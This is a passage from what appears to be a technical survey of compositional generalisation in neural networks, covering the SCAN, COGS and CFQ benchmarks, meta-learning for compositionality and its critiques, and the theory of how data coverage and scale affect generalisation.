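The combinations withheld from training in SCAN and COGS were chosen by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a procedure that could find the hardest fair split of any dataset generated by rules. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies for the network to translate into database queries.

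Keysers and colleagues call the rules that generate a question its atoms, and combinations of those rules its compounds. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" has familiar atoms in a new compound. A good split has similar atoms on both sides and compounds that are as different as possible. They measure the two differences as

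D_A = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.5 qₖ^0.5

D_C = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9,

where pₖ is the share of atom or compound *k* in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. Both measures are 0 for identical distributions and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common.

The unequal exponents make D_C more sensitive to whether a compound occurs in training at all than to how often it occurs. Suppose two compounds each make up half the test set. If one makes up 10% of the training set and the other 90%, D_C is 0.04. If the first never occurs in training, D_C rises to 0.46. With equal exponents, the same change would raise D_C from 0.11 to 0.29.

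In a random split of CFQ, both divergences are 0.000. The three splits that maximise compound divergence (MCD1, MCD2 and MCD3) have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of 0.02. The three networks that Keysers and colleagues tested scored above 95% on random splits but averaged below 20% on the MCD splits. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. According to *\*-CFQ* (2020), the same is true of networks designed for compositional generalisation.

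The measure predicts difficulty well, but Kim and Linzen object that an MCD split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, so a low score does not show which ability a network lacks. Such a split also lets some test compounds appear in training, whereas COGS keeps its withheld combinations out of training entirely. However, the method does not require researchers to choose which combinations to withhold, and *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted it to datasets that were not generated from a grammar.

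### Five separate tests

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argued that "compositional" covers several abilities and tested them separately. They used an artificial language of operations on strings, in which "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, describe the five tests:

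- Systematicity: can the network combine two words it has seen only in separate sequences?
- Productivity: can it handle sequences longer than those in training?
- Substitutivity: does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- Localism: does it give a phrase the same meaning inside a larger expression as on its own? For "reverse repeat A B", one can have the network work out "repeat A B", reverse the result in a second step, and compare that with its answer to the whole.
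- Overgeneralisation: does it apply a rule to exceptions, as children do when they say "goed"?

The last test treats some errors as evidence of composition, because only a learner that has a rule can overapply it.

The transformer that Hupkes and colleagues tested got 92% of ordinary examples right, but 72% on the systematicity test and 50% on the productivity test. On the localism test, the answers it gave when solving a problem in one step matched its two-step answers only a little more than half the time. So a network can recombine words fairly well without building up meanings from the innermost parts outward, and a single score for compositionality would not show this.

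### What raised the scores

Some of the original failures came from routine choices in design and training. A standard transformer has a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and it never learns to use the vectors for positions beyond its longest training example. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil Is in the Detail*, encoded the distance between words instead. They also rescaled the word vectors and trained for longer. Kim and Linzen had stopped training once performance on ordinary sentences levelled off, which can happen well before performance on the withheld combinations levels off. With these changes, transformers' accuracy rose from 35% to 81% on COGS and from 50% to 85% on the productivity test. It also reached 100% on a version of SCAN's length split with training examples of up to 26 actions instead of 22.

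Specialised designs and extra supervision solved more of SCAN. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) processes word order and word meaning separately. *Recursive Top-Down Production for Sentence Generation with Latent Trees* (2020) describes a network that builds its output as a tree and can link each input word directly to an output word. That link greatly improved its score on "jump", but it suits SCAN unusually well because "jump" always means JUMP there. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) trained an unmodified transformer to track its progress through each command. Scores on several hard splits rose from 10% or less to 100%, but the extra training signals came from the structure of the commands, so they in effect showed the network where the parts were.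 Meta-learning has also raised scores on SCAN and on the lexical part of COGS.

Furrer, van Zee and others (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, found that pretraining on ordinary text was more broadly useful than the specialised designs. It rivalled them on splits like "jump" and also helped on CFQ, where those designs gave no significant improvement.

The largest gains on SCAN's length split without specialised training came from prompting. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and others, 2022) had a model break a command into shorter ones, then solve them in order, using each answer in the next. With 14 worked examples, the model got at least 99% right on every SCAN split, including length. Ordinary step-by-step prompting got 16%. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli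 and others, 2022) extended the method to CFQ and averaged about 95% on the MCD splits. These results show that a network can handle new combinations of known operations when it works through them one at a time. But the prompts also showed the model how to divide the problem, which is much of what the benchmarks were meant to test.

Models that answer directly have improved less evenly. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two openly available models from 2024, on each benchmark. The table compares their best results with the original ones.

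| Split | Best original score | Best score in Fu and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 79.1% |
| SCAN, length | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| COGS | 35% | 83.9% |
| CFQ, mean of MCD1–3 | below 20% | 83.9% |

Scores on the length split have barely changed. The lower score on "turn left" is surprising for models thousands of times larger than those of 2017. However, Lake and Baroni had made "turn left" a tenth of all the examples they presented during training, and they got worse results when they didn't.

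A model that solved all 18 lexical cases in COGS and none of the three structural ones would score 18/21, or 85.7%, so a total of 81% or 84% is compatible with complete failure on new structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) reports that networks that translated sentences directly into formulas did well on many lexical cases but scored near zero on structural ones, while parsers that assemble the formula from the meanings of phrases were nearly perfect on both. On CFQ, MCD2 was the hardest split for Llama, at 76–77%.

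Fu and Liu also compared supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate the correct answer word by word, with reinforcement learning, which has the model produce eight complete answers and rewards the correct ones. Reinforcement learning improved every score in their comparison, usually by a few points. The largest gain took Llama from 11.9% to 23.4% on SCAN's length split. But when each model was allowed many attempts per question, the two kinds of training did about equally well. So the supervised models could often produce the right answer but ranked a more familiar pattern above it. This fits Vegner and colleagues' suggestion that a network may have the structure it needs but fail to use it in its output.

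*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) offers an explanation for why only some combinations fail. It trained SCAN models on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands and measured how much features interfered with each other by how far their vectors were from being at right angles. Combinations whose features interfered more were more likely to fail. The measure ranked combinations by difficulty significantly better than chance in every model that was neither almost perfect nor almost always wrong. This result would be expected if the networks hold their features in superposition.

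Whether success on SCAN is useful for anything else matters to the critics' argument. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) modified a transformer so that it did much better on SCAN, then trained it to translate between human languages. The modified network had no clear advantage when there was plenty of training data, but changes of this kind helped when there was little data or when the test sentences differed systematically from the training ones. Composition seems to make the most difference when examples are scarce, as we would expect from the counting argument at the beginning.

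### The format of the answer

A network can understand a sentence and still fail COGS by writing its formula incorrectly. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that this causes many of the failures and identifies three details of the formulas that strongly affect scores but have nothing to do with meaning.

Position numbering is one way this can happen. The verb is at position 2 in "The cake burned" but at position 5 in "The cake on the table burned". Because the COGS training set never puts a phrase like "on the table" in the subject, the main verb of a simple training sentence never comes later than position 3, as in "The book was squeezed". A network that works out who did what may still write the wrong number, and the scoring gives no credit unless the whole formula matches, even though replacing every x₅ with y would not change the meaning.

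*ReCOGS* rewrote the formulas in equivalent ways and removed demands unrelated to meaning, after which even basic networks began to succeed on splits where they had scored near zero. The resulting benchmark was still very difficult, so the format explains only part of the failure.

Kim and Linzen had considered a narrower version of this worry, that numbering caused the errors on deeply nested sentences. Only 0.5% of the incorrect outputs were right except for the numbers, which rules out numbering as the main problem for nesting. In 90.3%, the network stopped writing too early. But stopping early is also a problem with producing long outputs, and it need not come from misunderstanding the sentence. On ordinary test sentences with long answers, the transformer got only 13% right.

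### What a pretrained model has already seen

The "jump" split depends on the network never having seen "jump" combined with anything. A language model's training data contains "jump twice" and "jump to the left" many times before the model is tested on SCAN. The data may also include SCAN itself, which has been on the internet since 2017. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this combination leakage, and it undermines the third condition at the start of this section.

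Pretraining may expose a model to the withheld combinations, which makes a high score hard to interpret. A low score is more informative because the model failed despite that possible help, as Fu and Liu's models did on most of the length split.

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) consider SCAN, COGS and the Hupkes tests a poor fit for pretrained models and use ordinary English phrases instead. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, and a trenchcoat is a coat while a turncoat is not. They tested twelve models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could identify the relevant distinctions from the models' vectors more accurately than chance, but the models' answers were erratic. On one test, Llama 2 scored 78.0, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.0.

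Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the structure but do not reliably use it. The scores may not support a conclusion that strong. Three quite different models scored exactly 78.49 on that test. A model that always gave the more common answer would get that score if about 85% of the questions had that answer. Several models also scored exactly 33.33 on another test, which is the score for always giving the same answer when half the questions call for the other. A fall from 78 to 18 may therefore reflect a change in which answer a model favours. The classifiers show that the information is present, but not that the models use it.

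### Whether people would pass

Lake and Baroni assumed that people would have no trouble with the "jump" split, but did not test any. For COGS, Kim and Linzen relied on research about how children learn language. Children as young as 20 months can use a noun as an object after hearing it only as a subject. Before they turn three, they can use an invented verb in the passive after hearing it eight times in the active.

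The evidence is weaker for the structural cases. People can understand three to five levels of the nested clauses COGS uses, but the test goes up to twelve. The networks scored almost zero even on three to five levels, so the greater depth does not explain their failure. One CFQ question is whether five films "were executive produced, edited, directed, and written by a screenwriter's parent", and many people would need pencil and paper to translate it into a database query. Lake and Baroni said they might not expect people to generalise to very long action sequences. Losing count after forty actions does not show that a person lacks a rule for "twice", and a similar failure should not be taken to show that a network lacks one.

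The comparison is also unequal because people have used language for years before the experiment, while the networks of 2017 and 2020 started from random weights. Pretrained models are closer to people in this respect, but leakage is again a problem because their training data may contain the withheld combinations.

### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues avoid leakage by showing a language model every example in a small dataset and asking it to write a Python program that generates them. Each input is a string of four letters, and each letter has two possible values, so there are 16 examples. Each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, and each letter controls four of its squares.

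A program can describe the data by giving the effect of each letter separately or by listing all 16 examples. To tell the difference, Xu and colleagues convert each program into a table of inputs and outputs and count the entries, following the compression theory of Elmoznino and colleagues. A fully compositional table has 2 × (4 + 16) = 40 entries, and a plain list has 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every grid the program gets wrong adds another 20. If L is the total, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

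C = 100 × (320 − L)/280.

They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 30 datasets for each arrangement of the squares. The table gives the average scores for four of the models.

| Squares controlled by each letter | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 0 |
| One 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| One column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0 | 0 |
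| Four random squares | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

The letters are equally independent in all four arrangements, so a learner that looked for independent parts should do equally well on each. The models did well only when a letter's squares were next to each other in the text, which presents the grid row by row. Even with each letter controlling one row, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89.8 to 26.5 when the letters were no longer in the same order as the rows.

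On random squares, o3-mini's programs got an average of 0.07 of the 16 grids wrong, so they would have earned nearly full marks on a test of outputs alone. But its tables had about 318 entries. It had listed the examples, like the speaker in Evans's thought experiment who memorised every sentence.

The test measures more than recombination because the model must also discover the parts. When Xu and colleagues described the rules for random squares in words, the four models they checked turned them into correct programs at least 98% of the time, so the difficulty lay in finding the rules. A model whose program just lists the examples may also have judged a list acceptable. In a conventional version of the test, which gives eight examples and a new string to complete, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 100% right for rows, although its programs scored only 64.5. Across models, better programs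 did not reliably go with better answers. The method also needs hand-written rules for converting programs into tables, which would be hard to extend to larger tasks.

A fixed benchmark may also have peculiarities of its own, so Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues generated many random translation tasks and trained networks on each. The networks learned a task either completely or not at all, depending mostly on how many examples they saw of each step in the translation. This suggests that some of the difference between benchmarks comes from how well their training data cover each rule.

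### Comparing architectures from scratch

Another way to avoid leakage is to train small networks on data the experimenters control completely. In *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2026) trained 140 networks of seven designs to read sentences about a tiny world and produce a vector representing the situations in which each sentence is true. In an earlier version of the work (Brasoveanu and Dotlačil, 2025), that world had three people, three games, three toys and four locations.

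The networks do not write formulas, so the criticism of COGS's format does not apply. Instead, the researchers calculate from the output vector how likely each event is. If an event has a probability of P(a) beforehand and P(a|z) given the network's output, its score is

(P(a|z) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a)) if the probability rises, and

(P(a|z) − P(a)) / P(a) if it falls.

"Charlie beats Heidi" should make Charlie's winning more likely and Heidi's winning less likely. If Charlie's chances go from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If Heidi's go from 0.2 to 0.05, the score is −0.15/0.2 = −0.75. The network's result is the difference, 1.25. A network that had learned only that somebody wins and somebody loses would raise both scores equally and get 0.

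The tests range from new wordings of familiar situations to situations absent from training, such as Charlie playing with the doll. The researchers trained each design on two splits, each of which included what the other withheld, and the results did not depend on which toy they left out.

Designs of similar size did about equally well on the easy tests. On the hardest, two recurrent designs with gates significantly outperformed the transformers. Gates control how much of the past a network keeps at each step. A simple recurrent network without gates did not outperform the transformers, so Brasoveanu and Dotlacil attribute the advantage to the gates. Most designs did better when the target vectors included information about individual people and things. Sentences with more modifiers were harder.

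Nearly all current language models are transformers, so the result might support the critics if it also held for large networks. The experiment shows a real difference in what small networks learn from limited data, but it gives no reason to expect the same ranking among large ones. The four designs in the 2025 version had only about 66,000 parameters each and trained on about 6,500 sentences. At that scale, a design's built-in tendencies strongly affect what it learns, but a transformer with billions of parameters can learn from its data much of what a gate supplies in advance.

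## Training networks to compose by meta-learning

The networks in the original SCAN experiments learned a single language, and nothing in their training required them to pick up a new word and combine it with familiar ones. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer to do this by using 100,000 small artificial languages, each with its own rules. For each language, the network had to infer what the words meant from a few examples and then combine them. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality and claim that it answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

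### One episode

Each episode uses its own small language, defined by a hidden grammar that a program draws at random. Four invented words stand for coloured discs, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the discs of the words around them. The network receives up to 14 study examples and a query as one long string, and has to write the answer.

These study examples come from Lake and Baroni's *Supplementary Information*:

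| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. The last example shows that "kiki" applies after "wif". If "kiki" applied first, the answer would be "red pink" three times.

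One query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The words before "kiki" give green red green, and those after it give yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" swaps the two outputs, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. "Gazzer" appears only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, and the answer is longer than any in the examples.

During training, the network's weights change to make the correct answer more likely. In the next episode "gazzer" may mean red, or it may be a function, so storing its meaning in the weights doesn't help. The network can only do well by getting better at working out meanings from examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network must learn each new language from the examples alone.

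### People and networks on the same task

Lake and Baroni kept the grammar in the table out of training and used it to test both the network and people. They recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 studied the functions one at a time and then in combination. The examples stayed on the screen while they answered the queries. They answered 80.7% of the queries exactly right, and 72.5% of the queries whose correct answers were longer than any in the examples.

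Their mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of the errors, people gave one disc for each word, as if the functions were colours too. In 23.3% of the errors on the function that swaps its two sides, they kept the discs in the order of the words. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them followed both patterns and also gave each instruction a different meaning.

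To model these habits, Lake and Baroni trained the main version of their network on correct answers 80% of the time and on errors of these two kinds 20% of the time. When they sampled answers from it, 82.4% were correct, which was close to the human figure largely because of this training mix. When they took the network's most probable answer instead, the best of ten training runs got every query right, and the average run got 92.9%.

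They compared seven models by how well each predicted people's responses. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to those responses, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Model | With study examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic rules with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | not tested |
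| Meta-learning, copying examples only | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Meta-learning, correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Meta-learning, human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| Meta-learning, human-like answers on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

With study examples, a symbolic model that includes the human biases did about as well as the networks, so this task gives little reason to prefer a network as a model of people. The networks did clearly better on the task without examples, but they had trained on other participants' answers to it, while the symbolic model had only three hand-written biases. The comparison is more informative about the effect of training, because the transformer without meta-learning had the same design as the networks and got none of the test queries right in any of ten runs.

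### Shuffled meanings in SCAN and COGS

SCAN and COGS each have one fixed language, so Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words. In one SCAN episode "walk" might mean LOOK, and in another JUMP. The network had to infer each episode's meanings from ten examples.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
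| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS, lexical cases | 93.92% | 99.13% |

These are large gains on SCAN, but the shuffling also gives the network information missing from the original split. It turns "walk twice" into "jump twice" in some episodes, usually with a different meaning, so the network practises using "jump" in combinations. It also provides evidence, absent from the original training data, that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". For COGS, the researchers chose which classes of words to shuffle, such as common nouns, and argue that a learner could plausibly discover these classes from how words are used.

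The method had an error rate of 100% on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS. Shuffling words gives the network no practice at longer answers or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni suggest that better episodes could fix this, because the network handled long answers in the colour task. But those answers were longer only than those in the study examples, and the network had produced answers of up to eight discs throughout its training.

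### Failures on familiar rules

In a critique revised in January 2026, Woydt and colleagues reran one of the published networks on 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside. The network answered each query ten times, and in its three worst episodes it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst one, it confused a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "thrice". The only example of the "twice" word applied it to the result of the "thrice" word and gave six discs, but there would have been nine if both words had meant "thrice".

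On queries that Woydt and colleagues wrote for another episode, the network usually grouped the words consistently, but not as intended. It departed from its usual grouping for certain colours, even where both groupings give the same answer.

The three worst episodes out of 200 are not typical, since Lake and Baroni's average run scored 95.3% on such episodes. Woydt and colleagues also appear to have tested the version trained on 20% errors, so it may have learned to make some of its mistakes by imitating those errors. Imitation does not explain why it mistook "twice" for "thrice", because that is neither of the two kinds of error in its training.

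Woydt and colleagues also found that 179 of the 200 episodes used a combination of function rules that had occurred in training under other names. High scores could therefore come partly from recognising old combinations. Scoring the other 21 episodes separately would help to show whether they did. Lake and Baroni's own evidence against memorisation is a test with 26 rules that had never occurred in training, on which their best networks got more than 99% right. However, each of these rules filled eight places with copies of its arguments. Two arguments can fill eight places in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so training probably included many rules similar to each new one.

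In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) avoided the problem of imitated errors by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the grammar that people had learned, made up 100 new queries, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 queries right under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

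One of their queries has the form "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the correct answer with the colours above is green green green yellow green yellow. Across all assignments, the network got it right 46% of the time, or 64% when the study examples came in random order. It had succeeded on "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs by one word but is easier because its answer is six green discs, so their order doesn't matter. Accuracy on the harder query also depended on the colour of the word that the examples showed only by itself. With the examples in fixed order, it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although a rule for "zup" should work equally well for both.

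This result is the most damaging to Lake and Baroni's claim, because the query is no longer than those in training and uses only familiar words and rules. They had already conceded that their method would not extend to episodes unlike those in training, but they claimed that it works on new combinations within familiar kinds of episode, and it often fails on them here.

### Rules of unfamiliar lengths

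Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed "thrice" to mean other numbers of repetitions. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to give it just once. It could not copy the answer to such an instruction even when that answer was among the study examples.

A network that has never written nine discs may fail to do so because of how it handles positions, as transformers did on SCAN's length split. The authors therefore trained new networks. In one test, they left rules of length four out of training but kept shorter and longer ones, and the network could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. Output length is an unlikely cause, because the network had been trained to produce four discs in other ways, such as by combining rules.

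Nobody gave these new tests to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no difficulty with four repetitions after seeing three and five, and that seems right. People's performance on the 100 new queries is harder to predict, since they got about a fifth of the original queries wrong.

### Behaviour, errors and explanation

Both critiques object that Lake and Baroni measured only outputs, when the 1988 challenge was about the structure that produces them. Woydt and colleagues also criticise the network for having no step in which it could check a proposed rule against the examples before answering. A learner that checked would have noticed that "thrice" applied to three discs cannot give six.

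Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that a speaker who had memorised every sentence, like the one in Evans's thought experiment, would behave correctly, but that this would not explain why nobody understands only some of the sentences. They think a symbolic analysis explains this, while training a network until it passes a test does not.

Meta-learning does offer another kind of explanation, that learners become systematic because their experience rewards it. Irie and Lake (2024) defend this idea in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, arguing that researchers have underestimated networks by training them for one thing and testing them on another. If the explanation is right, systematicity should improve with experience. They cite findings that pre-school children, but not infants, can combine operations on pictures, though this difference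 could be due to age rather than practice. They know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience that a child has.

Human-like errors are evidence for a network as a model of the mind if it was not trained to make them. Lake and Baroni's network passed part of this test, since it predicted which queries people found harder, with a correlation of 0.788 over ten queries. It did less well in a further experiment. People avoided giving a new word a meaning that already belonged to another word 68.2% of the time, and did so less often when the examples contradicted this habit. The network avoided it 98.0% of the time whether or not the examples contradicted it, and Lake and Baroni concluded that the network has to train on the kinds of generalisation it will face. For the argument about AI, the results for the version trained only on correct answers matter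 more, because misreading instructions as often as people do does not make a network more useful.

The networks are public and have only about 1.4 million parameters, so researchers could examine their representations with a method like DISCOVER. That would show whether the network has one pattern for "surround" that it fails to apply to yellow, or several patterns that cover different cases.

### Extensions and ordinary pretraining

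Researchers have since applied the approach beyond invented words. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends it to abstract spatial reasoning, an application Irie and Lake had suggested. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that, after meta-learning, could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, it learned better when related trials were grouped than when they were mixed. Irie and Lake describe a similar approach to catastrophic forgetting. Each episode teaches two tasks in turn and then tests both, so training penalises a network for forgetting the first. These results show that the method works for more than one kind of problem, but in each case the researchers designed the episodes for that specific problem.

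If every skill needed its own training episodes, general intelligence would be seriously limited. Irie and Lake reply that ordinary text already contains such episodes. An article may introduce a new term and then use it in several new phrases, and a language model that has learned the term's meaning will predict those phrases better. Irie and Lake add that rare combinations may need extra training, and that language models are trained on trillions of words, while children need only millions.

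The main evidence against this reply is an old test from 2023, in which Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 the colour task. It got at most 58% right. Goodale and Mascarenhas take this as a sign that broad pretraining is not enough. But GPT-4 had at most 256 tokens, or pieces of text, to answer all ten queries, which left little room to work through them step by step. Its score also fell to 14% when the examples and queries came in random order instead of from shortest to longest. The sorted order gave some information about the length of the answers, but such a large fall suggests that GPT-4 had no stable grasp of the rules.

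A better test would be to train two language models from scratch on equal amounts of text, with one model's text containing no passages that introduce a word and then reuse it. If Irie and Lake are right, that model should be much worse at combining new words, even if it predicts ordinary sentences just as well.

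## How data coverage and scale affect generalisation to new combinations

The meta-learning experiments changed what networks practise. It may be enough to change which combinations their ordinary training data contain. Suppose a café sells ten drinks and ten snacks, and a customer wants to know what each of the 100 possible pairs costs. If drink *a* costs u_a and snack *b* costs v_b, the pair costs

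u_a + v_b.

The customer can only look at other people's receipts, each of which gives the total for one drink and one snack. Nineteen receipts are enough to work out all 100 totals if they cover tea with every snack and cake with every drink. For example, if tea with cake costs 5, coffee with cake costs 6 and tea with a biscuit costs 3, then coffee with a biscuit must cost 6 + 3 − 5 = 4. The customer still can't tell what tea costs alone, because raising every drink's price by 1 and lowering every snack's price by 1 would leave every total unchanged. The totals therefore depend on only 19 unknowns, not 20, and 18 receipts can never be enough to determine them.

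The 19 receipts can cover other pairs, provided that they link all the items. If we draw a dot for each item and a line for each receipt, the customer can work out every price when the lines join all twenty dots into one network. Suppose instead that the receipts cover every pairing of the five hot drinks with the five sweet snacks, and of the five cold drinks with the five savoury snacks. The customer then has 50 of the 100 prices and has seen every item, but cannot work out any of the other 50. Every cold drink could cost 1 more and every savoury snack 1 less without changing any receipt, but a cold drink with a sweet snack would then cost 1 more. One more receipt, for lemonade with cake, would let the customer work out all the remaining prices.

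The café might also add an adjustment w_ab for each pair, making the price u_a + v_b + w_ab. If w_ab can be anything, even 99 receipts give no information about the price of the last pair. Idioms pose the same problem because their meanings often can't be worked out from how their words are used elsewhere.

The calculation also depends on the customer knowing that the price of a pair is the sum of the two items' prices. Someone who didn't know this could find a rule that fits all 19 receipts but is wrong about every other pair. A neural network usually starts without this knowledge.

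### Which combinations the training data must include

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, worked out conditions like these for networks that draw pictures. The first, compositional support, requires every value of every part in the test to appear somewhere in training. The café's two separate groups of receipts meet this condition, so it cannot be enough for every problem.

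Wiedemer and colleagues gave their networks the position, shape, size and colour of two simple figures, and the networks had to draw both. Because one figure sometimes hid part of the other, the training data had to meet a second condition, called sufficient support. For each version of the back figure, the training pictures must vary the front figure enough to reveal every pixel of the back one at least once. They proved that under these two conditions and some technical ones, a model that fits the training data perfectly will also draw every new combination correctly. However, the proof assumes that the model already has the right rule for laying one figure over the other.

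As with the receipts for tea and cake, the training pictures in the main experiment varied one figure while the other stayed in a basic form. The networks' scores were R² values, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on new pictures of the kinds it was trained on, but −0.500 over all combinations. A network that drew each figure separately and had the overlay rule built in scored 0.957 and 0.951, respectively.

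Violating the conditions hurt even the second network. Its overall score fell to 0.895 when some positions never occurred in training, and the errors were concentrated at those positions. It fell to 0.589 when the figures were always so close together that parts of the back one stayed hidden. A variant that handled transparency scored 0.979 even though it could not meet the second condition, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

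In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues (2024) address the problem of separate groups with a condition called connected support. They trained one network to imitate another whose weights came from combining several modules. Support is connected if no group of modules appears only in combinations of its own members, unlike the hot drinks and sweet snacks. They showed that without connected support, a network can match all the training data and still contain the wrong modules. They also proved that a network can recover the modules, up to an ambiguity like the unknown price of tea, without training on exponentially many combinations.

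### When separate inputs are not enough

The ordinary drawing network failed even though it received each property as a separate input. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied this kind of failure in kernel models, which answer a question by comparing it with the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Here k measures how similar the new input x is to the training example xᵢ, and αᵢ is the weight that training assigns to that example. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed fixed representations that already separate the parts, and found that such models can still express only a limited range of functions.

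Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, and the similarity of two pairs depends only on which parts they share. A new pair shares at most one part with any training example, so the model's output for it can only be a constant plus an amount for each of its two parts.

A model that scores each new pair by adding one amount for the first item and another for the second cannot solve a task as simple as telling whether two animals are the same kind. Suppose the right answer is 1 for cat–cat and dog–dog, and 0 for cat–dog and dog–cat. The right answers add up to 2 for the matching pairs and 0 for the mismatched pairs. But the model's totals for the two sets must be equal, because each contains the same four amounts, so it cannot get all four pairs right if all are new.

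Most neural networks change their representations as they learn. In *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* (2024), Lippl and Stachenfeld show that such networks can solve a related task, inferring that A belongs with C after learning that A belongs with B and B with C. Separating the parts in advance is thus enough when each part contributes independently, but the network has to learn something more when the parts interact.

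### Scaling up data and models

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether a plain network would learn to compose if it simply had more data and more units. They built tasks from *M* modules, each a table of weights Θ. A task selects up to *K* modules, multiplies each by a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up to give the weights of a small network:

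y = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx).

Ω is a set of output weights that all the tasks share. The network being tested is a multilayer perceptron, which receives x and a description of the task and has to produce y. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32.

Redhardt and colleagues withheld up to 99.9% of the tasks from training. Performance on the withheld tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did consistently better, although they had more capacity to memorise. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons. The same patterns held in a second set of tasks, where an agent moves around a grid pursuing several rewards at once.

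The format of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules, up to three per task, R² was 1.00 when the network received the list of strengths or an instruction in words, and 0.97 when it had to infer the task from examples. R² was still 0.95 when another neural network scrambled the list.

Data coverage strongly affected generalisation, which suffered when a module never appeared in training or when groups of modules never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues proved that in the second case no learner can be guaranteed to find the right answer, because two different sets of modules can produce identical training data. Making a few modules more common did no harm, but making a few rare caused a noticeable drop in generalisation. The researchers suggest that a network can easily memorise the few tasks that use a rare module.

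They also proved that a multilayer perceptron can perform all these tasks, with an error of at most ε, using a number of neurons on the order of

1/√ε + M.

The proof constructs such a network. Its first layer adds up the weights of the selected modules, and later layers multiply the sum by x using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. ReLU units can approximate squaring with straight line segments, and ten segments between 0 and 1 keep the error within 0.0025. Only the addition depends on the number of modules, so doubling *M* at most roughly doubles the size of the network. Increasing *M* from 16 to 32 raises the number of six-module tasks from 8,008 to 906,192, so memorising soon requires a far larger network than composing.

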